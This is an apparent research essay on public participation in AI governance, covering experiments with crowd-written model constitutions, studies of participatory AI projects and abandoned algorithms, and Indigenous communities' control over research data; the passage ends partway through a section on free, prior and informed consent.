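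Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed how developers and researchers had tried to involve outsiders. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people, typically contractors, compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Another is red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave and may discuss the results with its developers. In both cases the developer decides what to do with the findings. Participants mostly helped to adjust a model and had no say in its purpose or training data.

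Suresh and colleagues called this limit a "participatory ceiling" and blamed it partly on companies. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, and firms answer to shareholders. They also have little legal liability for what customers do with the model, and a community board might criticise them in public. Even a university or public body would face another problem, because people find it hard to make rules for a system with no particular use. A high-school teacher could say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in the classroom, but would struggle to say whether a chatbot should prioritise "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

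### Layers between the model and its uses

Suresh and colleagues therefore proposed moving most participation closer to particular uses. They described three layers, named after the parts of a floor, and illustrated them with hypothetical cases, including a program that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes.

| Layer | What it contains | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The general-purpose model | The developer supplies the model and responds to demands from the layers above. |
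| Subfloor | Shared data, tests and rules for one field | Patient organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, adapt the model to them, and test it for risks they have identified, such as those to Black mothers. |
| Surface | One use in one place | Patients and staff at a clinic decide whether they want the tool at all and, if so, how a patient can opt out. |

The middle layer would save each clinic from collecting rare accents and testing for every risk itself. It could also give people bargaining power over the developer. In another case, a union of media workers pools its members' copyright claims and demands payment for the articles in a model's training data, which a single journalist could hardly do. The Nordic unions worked in much the same way.

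The proposal does not fully remove the ceiling on participation. A clinic can refuse the tool, but it cannot change the underlying model, and an adapted model inherits the original's biases. Suresh and colleagues also acknowledged that it is unclear who would be responsible for harm when three organisations have each built a part. Patient organisations may not have the staff or money to run the middle layer.

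### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic tried to involve the public in shaping its general model, Claude. The company trains Claude with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had chosen these principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, to find out what principles the public would write instead.

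Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company for the experiment reported in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample was meant to match the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not be matched on race because the company's tools did not track it.

Huang and colleagues accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The researchers did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it probably excluded many people who will encounter AI at a clinic or a benefits office without having followed the subject.

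The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or impossible to achieve with a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

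To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off there to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they feared that training might not work with a very different list.

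This rule stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it also removes whatever the groups disagree about. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, as did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Suresh and colleagues objected that the developers were still deciding what counted as "foundational". A principle that half the public rejects would be hard to defend, but users will ask the model about such conflicts, and without a relevant principle its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

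Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, but the public one had none. The researchers' own examples had included respect for non-Western perspectives and priority for the needs of marginalised communities. Neither reached the final list, and Huang and colleagues did not explain why.

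### What the public's principles changed

Constitutional AI turns such principles into behaviour roughly as follows:

1. The model produces two answers to a prompt from a database.
2. A second model, the grader, picks the answer that fits one of the principles better.
3. Many such choices train a third model to score answers.
4. The developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

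The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, so any difference between the models would come from the principles.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
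| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ test, nine kinds of bias) | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

Anthropic considered the difference in bias small but the only clear one. Bias fell especially sharply for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it. The harmlessness result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues also labelled the same scores "harmfulness". Whichever label is right, a 22-point lead on this scale means winning only about 53% of comparisons.

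When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, and the standard model declined to give a view. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one principle favoured the "least scary" response. Another principle favoured responses that show learning and improvement. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter, while the standard model correctly answered that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The participants had voted on short phrases without seeing how a model might apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggested showing people examples in future.

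Anthropic had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. When *C3AI* appeared in 2025, researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also thought it had probably been a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

### One principle in Claude 3

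In their instructions to participants, the researchers said they would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and promised people a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. They did train a chatbot on the rules, but it was experimental.

One principle from the public process reached a released model. Anthropic stated in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) that it had added the principle, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the ones it had published in May 2023. Anthropic credited the addition with reducing stereotype bias.

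The figure of one principle out of 75 slightly understates the public's agreement with the product, since Anthropic's constitution already contained about half of the public's ideas. But Anthropic chose which of the remaining ideas to adopt, and it had not committed to adopting any. The experiment was a consultation, but outsiders can trace its effect, which is not yet true of the Google sign language committee.

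### How a small group disappears from the count

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus partly to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", but this method protects a minority only if that minority forms one of the opinion groups.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposed rule, and 30 of them belong to a community that the rule would harm. All 30 vote against it, but 90 per cent of the other 970, who have little at stake, vote for it.

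| | Opinion group A | Opinion group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |
| From the harmed community, all against | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Votes in favour | 567 | 306 | 873 |
| Share in favour | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.3% |

The rule wins easily by majority vote. It also passes group-aware consensus, with a score of 0.872 × 0.874, or about 0.76. Without the 30 objectors the score would have been 0.81, so their unanimous opposition lowered it by only about 0.05. If Polis had put them in a group of their own, the score would have fallen to about zero and the rule would have failed.

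The real vote was even less likely to register such an objection, because participants saw only some of the statements. On average, at most about 140 people could have voted on each of the 275 remaining statements, so only about four of the 30 would have voted on the rule. They could only click "disagree", and their votes would have looked the same as those of people who found the wording clumsy. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, both for privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for any group, so their analysis cannot show whether the vote missed such an objection.

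For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups in the United States with 44 people from four demographic groups: women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans. Each demographic group met separately in two 90-minute sessions with different participants, and everyone received $150.

The participants discussed examples of a chatbot's behaviour instead of abstract rules. Experts on hate speech first listed the ways people demean each group. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on these themes, and picked those that were neither harmless nor obviously offensive. Participants rated each conversation, discussed it and rated it again. In each community's first session, they could also name missing themes, and the researchers used their answers to prepare the second session.

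In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships, and the chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from going to university. In another, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers. A participant found this only partly correct because it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. Latino participants did not want a chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

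The researchers wrote 38 rules from the focus groups' discussions and compared them with developers' published rules for three chatbots. The focus groups put more weight than the developers on impartiality, sources for factual claims and not making assumptions about the user. Avoiding harm accounted for about 11 per cent of the classifications assigned to the focus groups' rules, compared with 30 per cent for Claude's rules and 73 per cent for those of Meta's Llama 2.

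The national sample had also asked for impartiality, so focus groups of marginalised people weren't needed to discover that wish. The focus groups were more useful for identifying specific concerns, such as African American participants' concern that a chatbot might insult someone by guessing their race from their skin colour. The public constitution includes a principle that a model should accept people of all races and backgrounds, but it doesn't mention this risk.

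The focus groups had gaps too. Participants did not bring up human rights or long-term dangers to humanity, perhaps because the researchers had chosen conversations about demeaning speech. Everyone had to speak fluent English, and none of the four communities was defined by disability, the subject on which the national sample had the clearest effect. Bergman and colleagues admitted that the process was not fully participatory, since the participants did not write the rules or talk to the chatbot. It was also unclear whether rules like these would reduce harm better than a developer's own.

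### What staff at AI companies reported

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) looked at why companies did not seek more public input. The researchers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to very large firms, and three were outside experts.

The interviewees thought well of participation. Some saw it as an obligation to society, others as a way to build products that more people would buy. But they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public. Many had agreed to talk because they knew about participation, so Groves and colleagues concluded from their limited experience that the companies were probably doing little of it.

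One obstacle was that good relationships with a community take time and money before they produce anything a company can use. Few engineers have experience of such work. One interviewee was interested in participation but expected other research, such as making language models more truthful, to take priority. No team was clearly responsible for participation, and employees who took it up got little recognition. Companies also had no reason to publish what they learned, because rivals could use it and journalists could criticise it.

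Several interviewees worried about exploiting the people they invited. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could speak to "some Black people", hear that a product was fine and declare itself responsible. General-purpose models made public input harder, because staff could not tell participants how the system would affect them. One project that asked the public about AI in general lacked focus, and the company did not think it had achieved much.

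Groves and colleagues found that participation at these companies gave the public no decision-making power. Twelve interviews are too few to establish this for a whole industry, and they took place around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most experiments with public input into chatbots. They still help explain why those experiments were mostly short, separate projects. Most interviewees thought regulation could encourage more participation, and two pointed to the American approval process for medical devices, which involves patients. One interviewee expected companies to look for ways around any such rules.

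### Public input since 2024

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has run several public-input programmes. Its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants paid outside teams to develop ways of collecting public views, including online votes and chatbot-led discussions. Suresh and colleagues reviewed these and other public-input projects and found that many gave no explicit guidance on how to use the results.

Later work concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In early 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed examples of behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the company turned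 the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

OpenAI's project was broader than Anthropic's experiment because it was not limited to Americans, and it changed a document that OpenAI uses. But participants were responding to rules the company had already written, and high average agreement can hide a small group's objection, as the invented vote did.

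Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected it to change over time. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, meaning that the rest of Claude's training must be consistent with it. This does not give anyone outside the company authority. Anthropic says that publishing the constitution helps people give useful feedback, but giving feedback is a weaker role than proposing and voting on principles, as the 1,002 Americans did in 2023.

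In each of these programmes, the company decided which of the public's suggestions to adopt. Developers have some good reasons for this. Some suggestions cannot be carried out by changing a constitution, and the team behind the 2023 experiment doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. Principles can also conflict, and somebody has to decide which comes first. Bergman and colleagues pointed out that people's preferences are not always ethical, and that a community's rules might violate human rights or the law.

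There are also doubts about whom the participants in a binding process would represent. Huang and colleagues did not want to claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public, let alone that of users in other countries. A constitution may also need frequent changes, and the blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thought it obviously too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend.

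These are reasons to check the public's proposals before adopting them, but the company doesn't need complete discretion to do that. It could promise before the vote to adopt every principle that passed, except any that were unlawful, violated someone's rights or could not be trained into a model, and let an outside body rule on the exceptions. That would come closer to what Arnstein called partnership. It would also make getting the vote right more important. If the result in the invented example had been binding, the company could not have dropped the rule when the 30 people complained, unless the outside body agreed that it violated their rights.

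## What studies of many projects show about who decides and what stops them

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of the public's suggestions to adopt, and Amsterdam's officials could overrule the council that advised them on welfare. A few cases cannot show how common such arrangements are, so several research teams have each studied dozens of projects. Some counted which decisions participants could make, and others examined what led organisations to abandon a system.

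### What participants could decide

Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conference proceedings for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80, on subjects from healthcare to content moderation, and sorted them by the four modes of participation they had defined, from consulting people to letting them own the process. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

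Most of the projects collected people's views and left the specialists to decide what to do with them. In 68 of the 80 (85 per cent), participants stated preferences or values, for example in surveys, interviews or role-play. In 57 of those 68, participants were asked only once and contributed nothing else. Delgado and colleagues gave no separate figure for projects that only consulted people, but these numbers suggest roughly 70 to 85 per cent.

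Every project let participants shape the user interface, such as the way a system explains its results. Only eight let them influence the model itself, for example what information it uses or how high a score must be before it flags a case. Eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI, though this is partly a result of how the papers were found, since a team that decided against AI would not have written a paper about designing an AI system.

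Many of the interviewees had wanted to do more. One who worked in arts and entertainment admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Company employees had to fit participation into performance targets set by senior managers. Staff at AI laboratories similarly found that other work took priority. Academics had to publish quickly, and one had planned a multi-year project hoping to find a grant to pay for it. Another had started with people the team could easily contact, and regretted leaving out those it most wanted to help.

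### Why a newer catalogue looks more encouraging

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, starting from an earlier review of 95 and adding others from research and practice. The largest group was the 39 community-led projects. Another 26 used co-design, and 22 came under "participatory governance", which covers arrangements for overseeing AI. Only six were public consultations, and three were "co-governance".

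| | Delgado and colleagues: 80 papers | Mushkani: 131 projects |
|---|---|---|
| What a project needed to be included | A published paper on designing an AI system with participatory methods | A public record of some way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions |
| Participation in deciding what the project was for | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%) |
| Participation in building the model | 8 (10%) | 16 in training (12%) and 9 in development (7%) |

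Most of the difference probably comes from which projects were included. Mushkani left out projects that merely tested a product on users, which may be the most common kind. If 80 of 100 projects only asked for comments and 20 let participants influence decisions, a survey of all 100 would show influence in 20 per cent of them, but a catalogue of only those 20 would show it in every one.

The catalogue also depends on how organisations publicly describe their own work. Even where people are recorded as having helped frame the problem, they may not have been able to refuse the project. Some entries give participants little power. Mushkani's examples include the online registers where Amsterdam and Helsinki list their algorithms and accept feedback, yet few of the residents Amsterdam surveyed had heard of its register. Mushkani graded the evidence as strong for 98 of the 131 projects, but marked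 24 for further review, often because it was unclear whether they belonged in the catalogue.

Mushkani also points out that the catalogue is not a complete count. The searches were mainly in English and German, so a village project not described online in either language would be hard to find. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects.

Both studies did find that participants rarely help build the model. Some of that work needs specialist training, but much of it involves choices that people without that training can make. The volunteers and pantry workers in Pittsburgh set the weights of a food-donation algorithm without programming anything.

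### Who gets an invitation

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how participants are chosen. It draws on an analysis of 37 AI projects, including Masakhane, the Pittsburgh food charity and the feminicide alerts, and on interviews with five researchers about finding participants.

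The projects most often recruited people who would use the system (24 projects) or who supplied or labelled data for it (23). Only 14 recruited people the system would help make decisions about, though a project could recruit more than one kind of participant. These groups start with different amounts of power. A nurse can often disregard a program's advice, and a volunteer can stop labelling data. A patient or tenant whom the program scores can usually do neither, so taking part in the project may be their only way to influence it.

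Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, while participants did so in only five. Researchers have usually decided what they want help with before they recruit anyone. When participants approach researchers first, they can bring their own question. In one worker-led campaign, for example, workers pooled data to investigate how wages set by an algorithm affected their conditions.

In 22 projects, researchers recruited participants through organisations such as charities, unions and universities. An established group can advise its members and bargain for them, and people may trust it more than they trust a researcher. But the group also decides whom the researchers meet, and people who belong to no group are easy to miss. All five interviewees also relied heavily on personal contacts. One warned that researchers who stay too close to people they know end up "talking to the same people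 with the same interests". But approaching strangers often fails. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits and got no collaborations.

Sometimes the obstacle is the researchers' own institution. One interviewee left out a group of people the system would affect because getting approvals could have added years to the study. The interviewee later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

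The published papers contain little about who declined. Twenty of the 37 projects did not explain how they had recruited every group, and Kim and colleagues found that researchers had never written up some of their failed approaches. A community that turns a project down may have good reasons, such as past mistreatment by the same university. If the researchers then find a more willing partner, readers will learn only about the people who agreed.

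### Six phases of a campaign

People who were never invited to participate can still organise against a system. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) traced 40 such campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States. They found the cases through AI incident databases, experts and web searches, then built a timeline of each from news reports, court documents and social media posts.

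In 24 of the 40 cases, at least one organisation abandoned the algorithm. This proportion can't be generalised to all campaigns, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to study, and a campaign that nobody noticed would leave very little.

They divided the campaigns into six phases. One of their examples is from Pittsburgh. In February 2017, the city and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began a trial of software that predicted where crimes would happen, but did not tell the public.

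1. **Discovery.** People learn that the system exists, or that it does harm. In Pittsburgh this took 20 months, until the researchers published a paper about the trial in October 2018.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. Students at the university filed requests for public records, which showed that nobody had meaningfully consulted the communities the police were using the software on.
3. **Dissemination.** Critics take their case to a wider audience. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, the students formed a coalition, held online teach-ins and collected 3,600 signatures on a petition.
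4. **Dialogue.** The owners of the system respond to their critics, or try to discredit them. Pittsburgh stated that the trial had ended and that it no longer used predictive policing.
5. **Decision.** The owners keep the system, repair it or abandon it, or a court or legislature decides for them. In September 2020 the city council voted to ban predictive policing permanently.
6. **Death.** The organisation stops using the system and has to deal with its past effects. In Pittsburgh, Johnson and colleagues date this phase to the same vote.

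A campaign can skip a phase or return to an earlier one, and the time it takes varies greatly. The US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, Tessa, told a user to count calories and lose weight. The user posted screenshots, an association official accused her of lying, and two days later the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

Anyone could test Tessa and show others the result, but Pittsburgh residents could not do that with the police software. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were generally abandoned faster than those that organisations used to make decisions about people, who often did not know the algorithm existed. Marginalised communities are therefore likely to wait longer for an algorithm to be abandoned, since welfare offices and police forces run many of the systems that affect them.

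Going to court was slower still. In Idaho, disabled people challenged an algorithm that had cut their budgets for home care. Their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state agreed to settle. Press coverage sometimes worked much faster. Oregon had spent four years on a child-welfare tool, but decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story about racial disparities in such tools. Allegheny County kept the tool that Oregon's was modelled on.

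Early notice gave critics a chance to act before anyone was harmed. Missouri published its plan to have an algorithm decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups, outside researchers and nurses tested the rules on 1,200 patients and found that a large group would lose much of their care. The state then dropped the plan.

Affected people and their allies usually started these campaigns, but someone else made the final decision. In most of the abandoned cases, the algorithm's owner chose to stop, and in the rest a court, regulator or legislature forced the owner to stop.

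### When organisations stop, and why

Two other studies counted the stages at which organisations abandoned systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Data Justice Lab and the charity Carnegie UK, covers 61 government systems that were paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers found them by asking experts in each country and searching news and official documents, mostly in 2020. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Chappidi and Singh searched its record of organisations' responses for words such as "suspension", checked the 143 matching entries, and kept the 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. They also surveyed people who build or manage AI, who described 12 more cases.

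| | Redden and colleagues: 61 public systems | Chappidi and Singh: 91 database cases | Chappidi and Singh: 12 survey cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 31 after use began, 9 after a pilot, 3 in development, 18 banned in advance | 77 (85%) after deployment, 5% at the pilot stage, 5% at the proposal stage | 9 while defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model, 2 during retraining, 1 at deployment |
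| Pressure from outside | Criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24, legal action in 19 | Feedback from stakeholders in about half (48 in the text, 45 in a table) | Feedback from stakeholders in 6 |
| Problems inside | Government doubts about effectiveness in 31 | Technical problems in about a quarter, lack of resources in 4 | Technical problems in 11, organisational problems in 8, lack of resources in 6 |

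The rows on causes overlap because most systems had several problems. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, contributed to 81 of the 91 database cases but 3 of the 12 in the survey.

Chappidi and Singh used "stakeholder feedback" to mean more than feedback from affected communities. In the database, it included anger on social media, criticism from privacy and civil rights groups, and investigations by journalists. It can also come from customers and employees. The figure of about half therefore shows how often such feedback mattered, not how often the people affected by a system got it stopped.

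The public systems show more clearly how outside pressure and internal doubts combine. Of the 31 that governments used and then cancelled, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a legal challenge or government review. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly accused thousands of people of receiving too much in benefits, ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and campaigns against it. A government may find it easier to admit that a system doesn't work than that its critics were right, so the 31 mentions of effectiveness may understate the influence of protest.

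The 18 advance bans are the main exception to this pattern of late stops. Many concerned facial recognition, and city councils passed several after years of campaigning. Redden and colleagues cautioned that some police forces may already have tried facial recognition through outside companies.

The practitioners gave different reasons for abandoning projects. They could not get suitable data, the model performed badly, or buying a product was cheaper than making one. Most said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. They also described five projects that they thought should have been stopped but were not. In one, a practitioner warned that a program for reading leases might produce false information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". With only 28 respondents, recruited largely through professional networks, the survey cannot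 show how common these experiences are, but it covers a kind of abandonment that the database mostly misses.

An organisation that drops an idea in a meeting has harmed nobody, so there is no incident to report and usually no reason to publish anything. The same is true of many tools that fall out of use. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had made for non-profits were no longer running, in some cases because the organisation had changed how it collected data. Advisers opposed Amsterdam's Smart Check well before the pilot, and if the city had taken their advice, even Smart Check might be almost unknown.

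The recorded cases therefore suggest that organisations mostly stop AI systems after release and under outside pressure, but part of that pattern comes from how people keep records. We can't tell from these records whether communities quietly talked organisations out of many bad ideas or hardly any. The three studies of stopped systems also share some evidence. Johnson and colleagues searched the same incident database as Chappidi and Singh, and both Johnson and colleagues' study and the report on public systems include the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and the policing program PredPol.

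Even a good record of why a project stopped may not give the real reason. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced false information. When the university took it offline, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

### Systems that came back

Some of the entries that Chappidi and Singh left out of their 91 looked like victories at first. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued to run them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis and kept the rest. Several practitioners in the survey expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

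A local campaign can end one city's contract, but the company can keep selling to others. While Palo Alto and other cities were dropping PredPol, records requests revealed that its maker still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and it still maintains versions of the software. People in the next city may have to start over by finding out whether their police use it.

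Ending a system also seldom undoes its effects. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations did not revisit past decisions. British exam boards were an exception in 2020, when they replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, an algorithm severely cut disabled people's hours of home care. The state stopped using it after a court ruled against it, and later paid $460,000 to three of the people affected. Hundreds of others received nothing, and interRAI, which had developed the algorithm, did not have to contribute to the settlement.

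## Should affected communities have a right to stop a project?

People affected by an AI system can complain, campaign and sue, but they can rarely end it themselves. Whether they should be able to depends on what "stopping a project" means, because the phrase covers four powers, some much broader than others.

| Power | Example | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave as an individual | A tenant withdraws from a study of unpaid rent. | The study, with the other tenants |
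| Withdraw a community's data | A tribe takes back recordings of its elders. | The project, with data from elsewhere |
| End a study of the community | A tribal council tells researchers to leave. | Studies of other communities, and sometimes work on data the researchers already have |
| Block a system for everyone | A city bans a kind of police software. | Use of the software in other cities |

Research ethics rules commonly let a person leave a study. A community's right to stop a project is harder to arrange, because someone has to exercise it on the community's behalf. Blocking a system also denies it to people outside the community, who may want it.

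### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, had to sue a university to get their blood samples back. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to investigate an apparent diabetes epidemic. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, and between 1990 and 1992 researchers took blood from more than 200 people. The fullest account is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which relies mostly on an investigation the tribe and university had agreed to.

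The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had spoken to the Havasupai only about diabetes. The researchers soon concluded that genes did not explain the spread of the disease, but they kept the samples and shared them. Scientists at several universities used them to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, although the Havasupai believe their people originated in the Grand Canyon. In *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, Kabata (2024) counts 23 publications based on the samples, only eight of them about diabetes.

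The tribe found out in 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how the researchers had got permission. That May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation. The tribe governs its own land, so the order could end any further study there at once, but it could not apply to samples already in laboratories elsewhere.

It took the Havasupai Tribe seven years to get the samples back. The tribe and 52 of its members brought separate lawsuits, and a federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had made on its members' behalf. A state court then dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to support the sums they asked for. The appeals court revived the cases in 2008, and the parties settled in April 2010. The university apologised, returned the samples and agreed to work with the tribe on projects such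 as a new clinic (Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents, 2010). According to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010), 41 members shared $700,000, about $17,000 each.

Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the later research was lawful. The papers stayed in print. The members' lawyers had written that many of their clients had become afraid to give blood even for their own medical care, and a settlement could not easily undo that fear.

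An individual right to withdraw would have helped very little. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (2011) explains that US officials did not apply human-subjects rules to samples that researchers could no longer link to a person. Research on such samples can still harm a group if the samples carry the group's name. Havasupai people who had never given blood had as much reason as donors to object to a paper on inbreeding in the tribe.

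In 1985 a researcher collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth in British Columbia to study arthritis, then took the samples to new jobs in Utah and Oxford, where other scientists used them for unrelated work. The samples came back in 2004 after the tribe protested. Kabata reports that the Nuu-chah-nulth then set up their own ethics committee to control research on their members and in their territories.

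### Rules that Indigenous peoples wrote for researchers

The San of southern Africa wrote a code of research ethics after a dispute about who could give permission for research. In 2010 researchers published genetic data from four San elders in Namibia, who could not read and had given consent on video. Three universities' ethics boards and the Namibian health ministry had approved the work. San organisations objected that the researchers had never asked them for permission. Scholars still disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong.

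The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) requires researchers to approach San leaders before they begin, without assuming that the answer will be yes. The San Council manages the process from the joint design of the research idea through project approval to publication. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who contributed to the code, asked researchers to "come through the door, not the window". If researchers break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution again, and in extreme cases they might publish the researchers' names in a "black book".

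These penalties mostly affect a researcher's next project. They are a threat to an anthropologist who hopes to return, but a geneticist who already has enough samples has less to lose. A company that collects San recordings from the web can do so without ever approaching the community.

First Nations in Canada have sought control over research by keeping the data themselves. Their 1998 principles are ownership, control, access and possession, or OCAP. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information, and may seek control of research from start to finish. Possession means physical control of the data, which the centre calls the mechanism for asserting and protecting ownership. A community that holds the only copy can end a study by closing access. Te Hiku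 Media, the Māori broadcaster, has similar control because it keeps its models on its own computers and licenses their use.

The centre says that Western law does not recognise a community's rights in its information, which is largely why First Nations needed their own principles. Dozens of First Nations have since applied them, for example by passing privacy laws, setting up research review committees or signing data-sharing agreements. In 2011 the centre discovered that academics and others were misrepresenting OCAP, apparently to look as if they shared control with communities, and it later registered the name as a trademark.

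CARE is a broader set of principles that applies to Indigenous data anywhere. It stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the alliance published CARE in 2019 to complement FAIR, a set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four FAIR criteria even if the people it describes have no say in its use, so CARE sets out what researchers owe those people. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* states that anyone who works with Indigenous data should openly show how the work supports Indigenous peoples' self-determination. But CARE is a statement of principles, so a community that wants to stop a project still needs a contract, a law or possession of the data.

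### Free, prior and informed consent

The best-known claim to a collective right of refusal comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Several of its articles call for free, prior and informed consent. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) sets out what the words require:

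- **Free** means without coercion or manipulation. A people chooses its own representatives, helps to design the consultation and should not feel compelled to take part or continue.
- **Prior** means before any decision that lets a proposal go ahead, and as early as possible in its design.
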